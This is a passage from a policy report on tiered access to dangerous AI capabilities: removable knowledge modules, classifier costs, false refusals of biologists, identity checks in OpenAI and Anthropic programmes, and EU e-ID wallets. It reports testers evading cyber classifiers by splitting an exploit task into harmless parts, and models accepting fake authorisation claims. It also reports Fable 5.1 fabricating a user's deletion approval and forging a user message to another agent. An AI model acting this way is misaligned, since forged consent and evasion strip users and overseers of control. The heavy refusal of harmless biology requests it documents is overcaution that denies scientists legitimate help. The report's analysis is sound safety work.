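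All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. They don't show whether a model without its virology module couldn't help someone alter a virus, or whether switching the module on would give Dr Brandt a good answer. The models also hadn't had the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. That training might weaken the separation, or make the model refuse virology questions even with the module on.

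Some subjects may not separate cleanly. Vaccine research and weapons research, for example, share much of their biology. The modules in these experiments were also very broad. A student's question about how flu vaccines work and Dr Brandt's question about escaping an antibody would both draw on virology. To treat them differently, a provider would need narrower modules and training data sorted into the same narrower categories.

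A removable module could help with models that people download, where identity checks otherwise can't work. A developer could publish the core model and keep the virology module on its own servers for approved users. Nobody could get the missing knowledge from the core model by rewording a question, although they could still try to train the model on published virology papers.

### What classifiers cost and whom they refuse

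The evidence on classifiers comes from much larger models and from real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic. The first stage checks every exchange with very little compute, using signals the main model has already produced while writing its answer. If it flags an exchange, a classifier that needs more compute reads the question and answer together. The first stage can be oversensitive because it only passes exchanges to the second stage and doesn't refuse them.

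In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. It used less than a fortieth of the compute needed for the team's earlier single-stage version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, which raised refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased compute use by 23%. The compute needed to run classifiers of this kind is no longer a strong argument against them.

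The 0.05% figure is for classifiers that detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An access tier for dual-use work has to cover far more, much of it close to ordinary science. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests, and many about cybersecurity, to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions affected at under 5%. That share includes correctly flagged requests, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-refusal rate.

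Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology diversions by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Neither percentage measures how many honest requests the classifiers still catch. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

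Biologists bear much more of this burden than the average user. In June 2026, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the safeguards had cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives refusal rates for three other Claude models on biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxins, Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and 76.4%, and Haiku 4.5 refused no toxins. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 with about a sixth as many false refusals, so refusing most toxins doesn't require refusing many harmless sequences. Some of these refusals may come from the models' own training instead of a separate classifier.

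### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic already uses classifiers to give different users different abilities. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users it had vetted by hand from its output classifiers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, the model scored 55.8% with the general safeguards and 60.9% with the looser ones.

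The gap is far wider for the abilities the safeguards target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, wrote working exploits for known flaws in Firefox in 245 of 250 trials. Under the general safeguards, the classifiers diverted cybersecurity tests so consistently that Anthropic judged Fable 5.1 no more useful for such work than the older Opus 4.8. These results are good evidence that a provider can give some accounts a dangerous ability and withhold it from others.

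Outside testers spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, they got around the barrier by asking it for harmless-looking parts of the job, and obtained an exploit with help from a less capable model. The flaws it exploited were already public, and Anthropic expects weaker models to produce comparable results unaided, so the practical gain was small. But the same tactic defeats ordinary refusals, and a classifier that assesses each conversation separately can't detect the whole plan.

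### Claims typed into the chat

A classifier can recognise that a request involves breaking into a computer but can't establish whether the computer's owner has hired the user to do it. For high-risk security work, Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

The audit in Anthropic's system card gives some evidence of how models respond when users simply claim to be authorised. Another AI system ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with each model, many of them attempts at misuse, and a separate model scored the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, although it was more capable in most tests, so greater capability evidently doesn't make a model harder to fool in this way.

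The audit compares models across many kinds of scenarios and doesn't isolate the effect of claiming a profession. A direct test would ask a model the same medical questions with and without the words "I am a doctor" and compare the answers.

Even an honest user's conversation can contain a false authorisation, because the model may write one. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model, when it needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, supplied a quotation the user had never written. In another case, it started a second AI agent with a message written as if it came from the user. Such workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, but they are a reason to keep permissions in an account record that neither the user nor the model can edit.

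### Real users

Calculating a false-refusal rate requires knowing which requests were harmless. For one test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had a language model read past sessions and decide which were purely defensive. This method is reasonable when someone is repairing a known flaw in their own software, but it wouldn't work for Dr Brandt's question. Error rates measured this way are therefore most reliable for requests whose purpose is clear from the text, where a credential matters least.

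A provider could learn more from a trial with verified physicians. It could open a tier to a random half of them, then compare how often each group got the help it needed. It would also find out how many eligible physicians never applied or gave up during the check, which it could not predict by testing a model.

Attackers are harder to study. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to trick Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers with prompts, but their task didn't include borrowing, buying or stealing an approved account. Someone with such an account wouldn't need to trick the classifier.

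## What AI companies check today

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves who gets an approved account. Both vet individuals and organisations for computer security work, and those they approve can get help that the companies' models refuse to give everyone else. For biology, OpenAI vets organisations only. It also checks individual medical licences, but to admit clinicians to a free version of ChatGPT rather than to approve them for biology work.

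### Photographs of physical documents

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking for identification from developers who use its API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, verification required a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. The limit made it harder for a banned developer to return under a new company name, unless they used someone else's ID.

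Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step". It covered the organisation but not each person who used its account, and criminals could hijack the account afterwards. Litan wanted companies to watch for abnormal behaviour as well.

Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require business verification, identity verification or both before it opens certain models and features. The business check may compare an organisation's details with official registration or tax records. It can therefore already draw on state registers, though of companies rather than professions. For the identity check, a person photographs an original document and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

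Ordinary users may face a check too. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for a government ID and makes no exceptions. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* is similarly vague about triggers. It mentions access to "certain capabilities", routine platform integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures, so users can't easily predict when they will be asked. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a narrower account from a company spokesperson in June 2026. The spokesperson said a new policy on ID requests applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic now also uses identity verification to admit people to its security programme.

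Persona, a private firm, runs the identity check for Anthropic and holds the images. Users who pass can still be banned. The June version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed reasons including being under 18 and having created the account in an unsupported location.

Anthropic does not accept "digital or mobile IDs (such as mobile driver's licenses)", and OpenAI does not accept mobile driving licences or digital ID cards. Holders of a German identity card must photograph the physical card, even though it supports online login at the EU's highest assurance level.

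The companies don't say why they refuse digital IDs. OpenAI lists digital cards beside screenshots, scans and "electronic replicas", which suggests that its process treats every ID as a picture. A picture of a phone screen is easy to fake, while a signed credential sent straight from a wallet app is much harder. To accept such credentials, however, OpenAI would need to recognise the signatures of many issuers, whereas it can photograph passports from almost anywhere in much the same way. The refusal probably has more to do with how the companies built their checks than with any doubt about state e-IDs.

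### How OpenAI's security programme grew

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced the company's first trusted access programme for security work. Filters meant to stop attackers had also hindered defenders, because both may ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The programme let individuals reduce this interference by verifying their identity. Researchers and teams who needed more access could express interest in an invitation-only scheme with more permissive models.

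By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) defended identity checks partly on fairness grounds. The company wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organisations, eight of them banks or investment firms. OpenAI also gave its permissive model to government testers in the US and the UK.

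The criteria have become harder to describe as objective. OpenAI now considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A passport can't show whether an applicant meets the last criterion, so OpenAI must decide case by case whose defensive work matters most. This criterion resembles the differential access strategy, under which developers favour defenders whose work protects many other people.

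In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme as Daybreak, with tiers called Blue and Red. Blue is for work such as analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and confirming that fixes work. Red is for advanced research into security flaws and for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Before then, the leading models had often refused many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

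Individuals can apply for Blue. Red is for organisations, with a few exceptions that nobody can apply for. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires a company to fill in a form, pass a business check by Persona and then go through OpenAI's own review of its eligibility and suitability. If OpenAI approves the company for Red, the company's staff must log in through its single sign-on system, which lets the company control their accounts centrally.

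The newest specialised model, which OpenAI released in November, requires a further approval. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. To use it through the API, an organisation must by default also register the network addresses its requests will come from.

### What Blue and Red change

Earlier in 2026, the programme had a simple ladder. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised offensive testing. The effect of an approval now depends heavily on which model the user picks:

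| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for staff of Red organisations | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
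| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Suppose two researchers both hold Blue. One works inside an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red, and the other works alone. The employee can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, but the independent researcher can't, even if both showed the same kind of passport. On the GPT-6.2 models, Blue makes no difference for either researcher. As OpenAI's models have become more capable, a personal identity check gives access to less of what they can do, and an employer's standing matters more. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

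OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login, for accounts with different levels of access. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available with Red access, completed 95.0%. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

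Blue did so little here because it only removes the filters around the model, and the model's own training still leads it to refuse. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less. If a provider's credential check only lifts its filters, verified users may still not get much more help with the most sensitive work. OpenAI intends Blue for less aggressive tasks than the ones in this test, so the 2.0% figure doesn't mean that Blue is useless.

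OpenAI published one of the test requests, which was for the complete code of a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts Chrome's cookies. The request included no reason for wanting the tool. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three configurations refused. Once a model complies with such requests, safety depends on whether OpenAI approved the right organisation and whether that organisation gave access to the right staff.

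Approved users still get the standard safeguards until an administrator switches Daybreak on for them or their project. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users must then also switch it on themselves before making a request. OpenAI forbids organisations from passing this access on to their customers.

### Security keys and a verification error

An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, a completed identity check and a physical security key, a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone to log in. Biometric Update reported in July that OpenAI had given existing members until 1 September 2026 to adopt a key. OpenAI now gives the deadline as 1 October.

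The device must hold a private key that nobody can copy off it, and must send OpenAI signed information about its model when the user registers it. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. A stolen password is therefore not enough to log in. This login protection is close to that of the top US assurance level. The identity check, which involves a photographed document and other signals such as the condition of the user's device, looks more like the middle level, though OpenAI doesn't claim to meet either. Blue accounts therefore seem better protected against account theft than against people who sign up under a false identity.

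Members can lose Blue if they turn off the extra account security, no longer have a qualifying key or drop to an ineligible plan. A member who lost access over account security has to verify again even after restoring the settings, and may fail. Someone who has lost every key can start recovering the account with a saved recovery code, then has to wait 48 hours. Without a code, they may lose the account permanently.

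These rules can exclude people who have already passed the identity check. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a member describes having a work email address that couldn't enrol in the required security scheme. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account. The member created one, completed Persona's check and got a message saying that either OpenAI couldn't verify the member's identity or the account was ineligible, so the member couldn't tell which problem to fix.

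OpenAI has also admitted to a technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault and withdrew Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and asked those users to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. OpenAI hasn't said what went wrong or how many accounts were affected. The process may have approved people without checking them properly, which would explain why fixing it meant removing access. If so, some users had reduced safeguards without adequate verification.

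The correction may have hurt legitimate users too. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a forum user reports losing Blue because of the fault after having it for more than a month. The user reapplied and was found ineligible, and support staff said they couldn't restore the old result or change the new one. This is one person's account, and the second decision may have been correct. But OpenAI's rules say that support staff can't override a verification result or explain the checks behind it, so a wrongly refused applicant would have little basis for contesting the decision.

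The organisation check has had a similar problem. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user blamed a failed verification on a language mismatch in the document-reading software. Support staff replied that the system didn't allow another attempt, even though the user had the documents ready. OpenAI's current instructions allow retries or appeals in some cases.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to its strongest security model through Project Glasswing. In August, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it would expand a separate verification programme. That programme originally had one level of access but has had three since October, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives unusually detailed rules for each.

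Defense Access covers everyday defensive work, including analysing malicious software. Individuals can get it if they pass the identity check, describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Applicants don't need a professional qualification. This suits independent researchers and "bug bounty hunters", who earn rewards by reporting flaws in other people's software and may never have needed a certificate.

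Red Team Access covers authorised break-ins and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, each for up to 75 people. A testing firm needs independent evidence of its standing, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can show that it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Anthropic asks for links to a public registry or certification directory where possible, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

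Of the programmes described here, this comes closest to using a professional register to control access to a dangerous capability, but the individual certificates Anthropic names aren't state licences. They mainly show that someone knows how to break into computers. That is useful evidence of a genuine career, but a criminal would want the same skill. Anthropic therefore asks for other evidence too, though it still relies on the applicant to tell the truth. An in-house team, for example, must describe its organisation's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

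Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks. Each organisation may have up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application "in depth in collaboration with the US government", so a state helps decide who gets this capability. Its role is to help review organisations, rather than to issue credentials that individuals could present.

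An honest and competent team may still fail verification. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers the laws where an organisation operates, the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Two people with the same certificate may therefore get different answers if they work in different countries.

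Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It normally requires customers to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. To limit damage from stolen access, it requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys, the codes that their software uses to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting API keys for that tier and require logins that resist phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into revealing their login details.

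Some activities are off limits at every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so if a certified tester with Specialized Access asked Dr Brandt's question about antibodies, the biology safeguards would still apply.

### Biology programmes for organisations

OpenAI offers biologists two routes to greater access, both through an institution. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers OpenAI's general models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for their organisation, and the proposed research must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, laboratory support, and clinical and public-health work.

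In the terms, OpenAI asks the organisation to state that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insiders, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend the organisation without a refund, and may require it to cover third-party claims if someone uses its login details in breach of the terms. This closely resembles the institutional vouching that Feldman and colleagues proposed, in which a university or company answers for the scientists it endorses.

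The other route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences. OpenAI limited access in April to qualified business customers in the US (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. These organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved users.

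GPT-Rosalind also has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reading the literature and planning experiments, and combines an older model with stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model. Lead scientists at US university laboratories can apply on behalf of their laboratory through a separate academic plan. Approval for one laboratory doesn't cover the rest of the university, and a university email address isn't enough to join.

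Dr Brandt's medical licence wouldn't qualify her to apply to either programme. Her hospital could apply for Trusted Access for Biology, whose approved uses might well include her patient's case. The hospital would then have to take responsibility for how she and her colleagues used the access. OpenAI's terms describe approved purposes but don't specify which questions approved users can get answered, so she couldn't be sure beforehand that she could use the model to find out which viral changes make an antibody ineffective.

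### What a clinician's licence unlocks

OpenAI requires a professional licence and a national provider number for access to ChatGPT for Clinicians. The product is open to physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the US.

Once admitted to OpenAI's product, clinicians get free use, medical literature searches with citations, help drafting referral letters and patient instructions, and continuing education credits. They can also sign an agreement that allows them to enter protected patient information. None of these features is a dangerous capability that the company withholds from others, and OpenAI's description of the product doesn't mention looser biological safeguards.

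So if Dr Brandt practised in the US, she would have good reason to join but no reason to expect a different answer about her patient's virus. The product shows that an AI company can check licences at sign-up and build a service around the result. It can't show whether a licence requirement keeps dangerous information from attackers, because an impostor who got in would gain little more than a free clinical assistant. Its use could still show how often the licence check rejects genuine clinicians, a problem that any riskier tier would also have.

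### The programmes compared

| Programme | Proof asked | Who checks it | What it unlocks | Where it is offered | How users lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | A physical ID, business details or both | OpenAI, sometimes against official business records | Certain models and features | Supported countries, for ID checks | Trying to verify several accounts may lead to a block |
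| Daybreak Blue, individuals | A physical ID, a paid plan and a security key | Persona, then OpenAI | Fewer security refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models | Some regions | By dropping the key, the security settings or the plan |
| Daybreak Red | Business details, a security purpose and single sign-on | Persona, then OpenAI | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised security models | Some regions; organisations only | OpenAI's guidance lists no specific grounds |
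| ChatGPT for Clinicians | A US provider number and a licence | An outside firm | Free use and clinical features | US | OpenAI's guidance lists no specific grounds |
| Trusted Access for Biology | Affiliation, research purpose and internal controls | OpenAI | General models for approved biology research | No countries specified; organisations only | OpenAI may suspend access at its discretion |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisation details, research purpose and safety controls | OpenAI | Specialised life science models | Worldwide for eligible organisations; a separate plan for US university laboratories | OpenAI's guidance lists no specific grounds |
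| Anthropic identity check | A physical ID and sometimes a selfie | Persona | Certain capabilities, or an appeal for a flagged account | Accepts IDs from most countries | Anthropic may ban accounts that break its rules |
| Anthropic Defense Access | An ID or business details, and a description of the work | Persona, then Anthropic | Fewer blocks on defensive security work | Paid plans; individuals and organisations | Anthropic may withdraw it for policy violations |
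| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | Business details, evidence of security work and strict account controls | Persona, then Anthropic; the US government joins Specialized reviews | Authorised break-ins, including critical systems at the higher tier | Business plans; organisations only | Anthropic may withdraw it for policy violations |

### Results the companies have published

OpenAI has published more about what its approved users can do than about whom it approves. Besides the completion rates, it reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. Google fixed a V8 vulnerability after OpenAI reported it. OpenAI describes these as results of its own work with the model, so they are stronger evidence of the model's value than of the value of giving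 it to verified outsiders.

The one testimonial from an outside customer comes from Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, who says the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the customer, and part of the improvement came from a more capable model rather than fewer refusals.

Anthropic publishes target waiting times of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand is currently causing longer delays for Red Team Access. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guidance for these programmes gives the number of applicants, the share refused, or the number of approved accounts later suspended for misuse. OpenAI admitted its verification error but didn't say how many users it affected.

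Even those totals would be hard to interpret. A refused applicant may be a criminal or a researcher with a blurry passport photo. A low number of suspensions could mean that few attackers got in or that monitoring missed them. An outside auditor could learn more by rechecking a random sample of approvals and refusals, and by submitting test applications with forged documents or borrowed identities. The results would show how often honest applicants are wrongly refused and give some idea of how much effort an impostor needs to get through.

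## National digital identity systems in use

OpenAI and Anthropic verify users from photographs of identity documents, even in countries where people can prove their identity online with a state e-ID. To rely on an e-ID, an AI provider would need to know how many people hold one, whether private companies may use it, and what happens when it fails, all of which vary widely by country. In Malta, people can already use an e-ID login to get a ChatGPT subscription.

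### Malta's course and subscription

Since May 2026, citizens and residents of Malta aged 14 or over have been able to take a free online course about AI and receive a year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of ChatGPT. They can choose a Microsoft subscription with the Copilot assistant instead, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026).

The participant first logs in to the course website with a state e-ID account. According to *How to Claim One Year of ChatGPT Plus in Malta* (Zheng, 2026), this requires a password, a second factor (a text message or an authenticator app) and the number on the back of the Maltese identity card. The participant then completes three modules, which take about two hours in total and cover the basics of AI, AI in everyday life and AI for learning. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), the state agency in charge, then emails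 the participant a code to redeem for the chosen subscription (Expatax, *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus*).

The identity check therefore happens on the course website, before OpenAI is involved. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) leaves distribution to MDIA and doesn't mention the e-ID. OpenAI may learn nothing from the state except that somebody has a valid code. The contract might show whether this is the case, but the Maltese government won't publish it. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that the economy minister called the contract commercially sensitive and offered to let one opposition MP read it in confidence.

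A code sent by email is also easier to pass on than an e-ID. The terms in MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* make the subscription personal and revocable, and forbid participants from selling it or giving it away, but it is unclear whether anyone checks that participants comply.

Malta's scheme matters little for safety, because the code unlocks a subscription that anyone can buy and doesn't loosen the model's refusals. In GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*, MDIA's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, called the subscription a "carrot" for taking the course. The scheme slightly resembles the proposed AI driver's licence, which also combines an ID with a course, but nobody in Malta has to take the course to use AI. As with ChatGPT for Clinicians, an impostor would gain little, so the scheme doesn't show how well its check would protect something dangerous.

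Malta's AI for Everyone programme shows that a state can run such a scheme quickly for many people. About 6,000 people signed up in the first 48 hours. After seven weeks, more than 29,000 had started and 15,839 had finished and received a subscription, according to BusinessNow's *15,839 complete AI for Everyone programme since its launch*. Illum reports that by early November about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000, or between 5% and 6% of Malta's population, had finished.

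The 18,000 people who had applied but not finished may have lost interest, had trouble with the website, or still been working through the modules. The figures don't distinguish between these groups. They also exclude people without an active e-ID account, who can't apply. MDIA expected some people to need help, so before the launch it trained older volunteers to take their neighbours through the course on a laptop in parish churches. Brincat says the take-up was very good.

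### The EU wallet's missed deadline

Malta's scheme works with a national account built for Maltese services. The European Digital Identity Wallet, or EU wallet, is a phone app meant to work across the EU. People can use it to store a state-issued identity and other credentials. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer at least one wallet.

The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires the wallet to be free for individuals and to meet the EU's highest assurance level. The wallet must let users share selected facts about themselves, use a pseudonym where the law allows it, and see a log of every service they have dealt with.

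The first technical rules took effect on 24 December 2024, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). Each country had 24 months from that date, which set the deadline at 24 December 2026.

Almost every country will miss the EU's deadline for providing a digital identity wallet. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three countries that had delivered a wallet and 24 that would be late. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official responsible for digital transformation, said practically no country would be on time. The two may be counting different things, since a government can release an app before anyone has certified it. RIA reported that by May three countries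 had applied for official approval of their wallets.

Certification is the main obstacle. Assessors designated by each member state must confirm that a wallet meets the requirements, and a certificate lasts up to five years if the wallet is checked for vulnerabilities every two years. Early in 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wrote that no wallet had been deployed or certified and that it did not expect the security standard assessors need by the end of the year. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes this from the agency's draft certification scheme. According to Ozols, the Commission was still working on the certification requirements in December.

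The wallets don't yet work together reliably either. At a test event in late 2025, developers brought wallets from 11 EU member states. When they tried their software with one another's, 74% of the tests succeeded, but only 44% succeeded against the Commission's reference version, which shows how the system should work. These were early products and the event was meant to expose faults, so the figures have probably improved. Still, an AI provider would need to accept wallets from 27 countries, and each one that behaves slightly differently would lead it to wrongly reject more users.

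In a review of 42 digital policy recommendations, the Council of the EU found "significant progress" on only one, the digital identity wallet, partly because all member states were developing one. Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?* seems to contradict this, as it reported in December 2025 that Bulgaria hadn't begun work on a state-provided wallet. In any case, a provider can't accept a wallet that is still in development.

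### What an AI provider would have to do to accept the wallet

A company that wants to rely on the EU's digital identity wallet must first register in the member state where it is established, which for OpenAI would be Ireland. It must give its name and contact details, say what it will use the wallet for, and list the data it intends to request. The state publishes the entry, and the company may not ask users for anything outside its list. If OpenAI registered only to ask whether users were licensed physicians, it couldn't also ask for their home addresses.

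This kind of registration lets the public see what a company will ask for, but it doesn't involve judging whether it is sensible to require a medical licence for questions about viruses.

Registers are also delayed. Estonia expects the first version of its register at the end of 2026 or the beginning of 2027, and RIA says companies can register only after that. The certificates that companies will use to identify themselves to wallets are still in development.

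Under the wallet's rules, relying parties may not refuse pseudonyms unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user. No EU law appears to require AI companies to identify people who ask about pathogens or software flaws, so on a plain reading Dr Brandt could prove that she is a physician and decline to give her name. This would protect her privacy, but the provider would lose part of the named record that supporters of licence checks count on to deter misuse. A legislature could restore that record by making identification compulsory for certain capabilities.

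The other rule makes the wallet voluntary. Services may not disadvantage people who don't use it and must keep other existing ways of proving identity open. An AI provider in the EU would therefore have to keep another way into a tier, such as the photographed passport, and an attacker would choose whichever method was easier to cheat. The wallet would make verification more convenient and more private for honest users, but wouldn't necessarily make the tier harder to enter by fraud.

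### Whether ChatGPT must accept it

The regulation also obliges some companies to accept the wallet when a user asks. Very large online platforms, a category in the EU's Digital Services Act for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must accept it if they require users to log in. Medium-sized and large companies must also accept it in sectors where the law or a contract requires strong authentication, meaning at least two independent factors. These sectors include banking, telecoms and healthcare. RIA says this second duty starts at the end of 2027 and warns that its exact scope depends on further EU rules and national laws.

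On 31 August 2026, the Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, although it is also large enough to qualify as a platform, which is a separate category. Until then, only Google Search and Bing had been classified as very large online search engines. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission chose this category because ChatGPT answers users' queries partly by searching the web.

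Under this label, ChatGPT seems to fall outside the duty to accept the wallet, which mentions platforms but not search engines. However, EAPIL's *The European Digital Identity Wallet* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the duty as covering search engines too, though it appeared two years before anyone had to apply the rule to a chatbot. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the point.

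ChatGPT might still fall under the duty for companies that must use strong authentication. Baker McKenzie's *European Union EUDI Wallet harmonizes identification and age gating* (2026), a law firm's briefing, interprets the duty broadly, as covering everyone obliged "either by contract or law" to identify users with two factors. OpenAI requires individuals with Daybreak Blue to use a security key, but it set that requirement itself, and the duty seems aimed at companies required by someone else to use strong authentication.

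Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is more likely to be covered because X is already a very large online platform. Where X requires people to log in to use Grok, it will probably have to let them log in with a wallet.

Even a company with a clear duty to accept the wallet would be required to accept it only for logging in, and could collect only the minimum data its service needs. The regulation would give AI providers access to a strong credential, but they could ignore any information in it about a person's profession and keep giving every user the same answers.

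### Estonia's card and the 2017 flaw

Estonia has had an e-ID since 2002, which makes it a better guide to long-term use than the EU wallet. The identity card is compulsory for citizens from the age of 15, and nearly all of the country's about 1.4 million residents have one. Banks and other private companies have accepted it for login for years, so an AI provider could do the same today.

The card's chip holds two private keys, one for logging in and one for legally binding signatures, each protected by its own PIN. To log in, the holder puts the card in a reader and enters the login PIN. The chip then signs a random number from the website, much as Dr Brandt's wallet does for the AI provider. The website checks the signature against the card's certificate, which links the key to the holder's name and personal code. The private key never leaves the chip, so a thief needs both the card and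 the PIN.

This security depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one. In August 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic warned the Estonian authorities of a flaw in the cards' keys. Software on the chip, made by the German company Infineon, had picked the prime numbers behind each pair of keys from too narrow a range. Anyone with a card's public key could calculate its private key, which the researchers estimated would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. The flaw affected roughly 750,000 Estonian cards.

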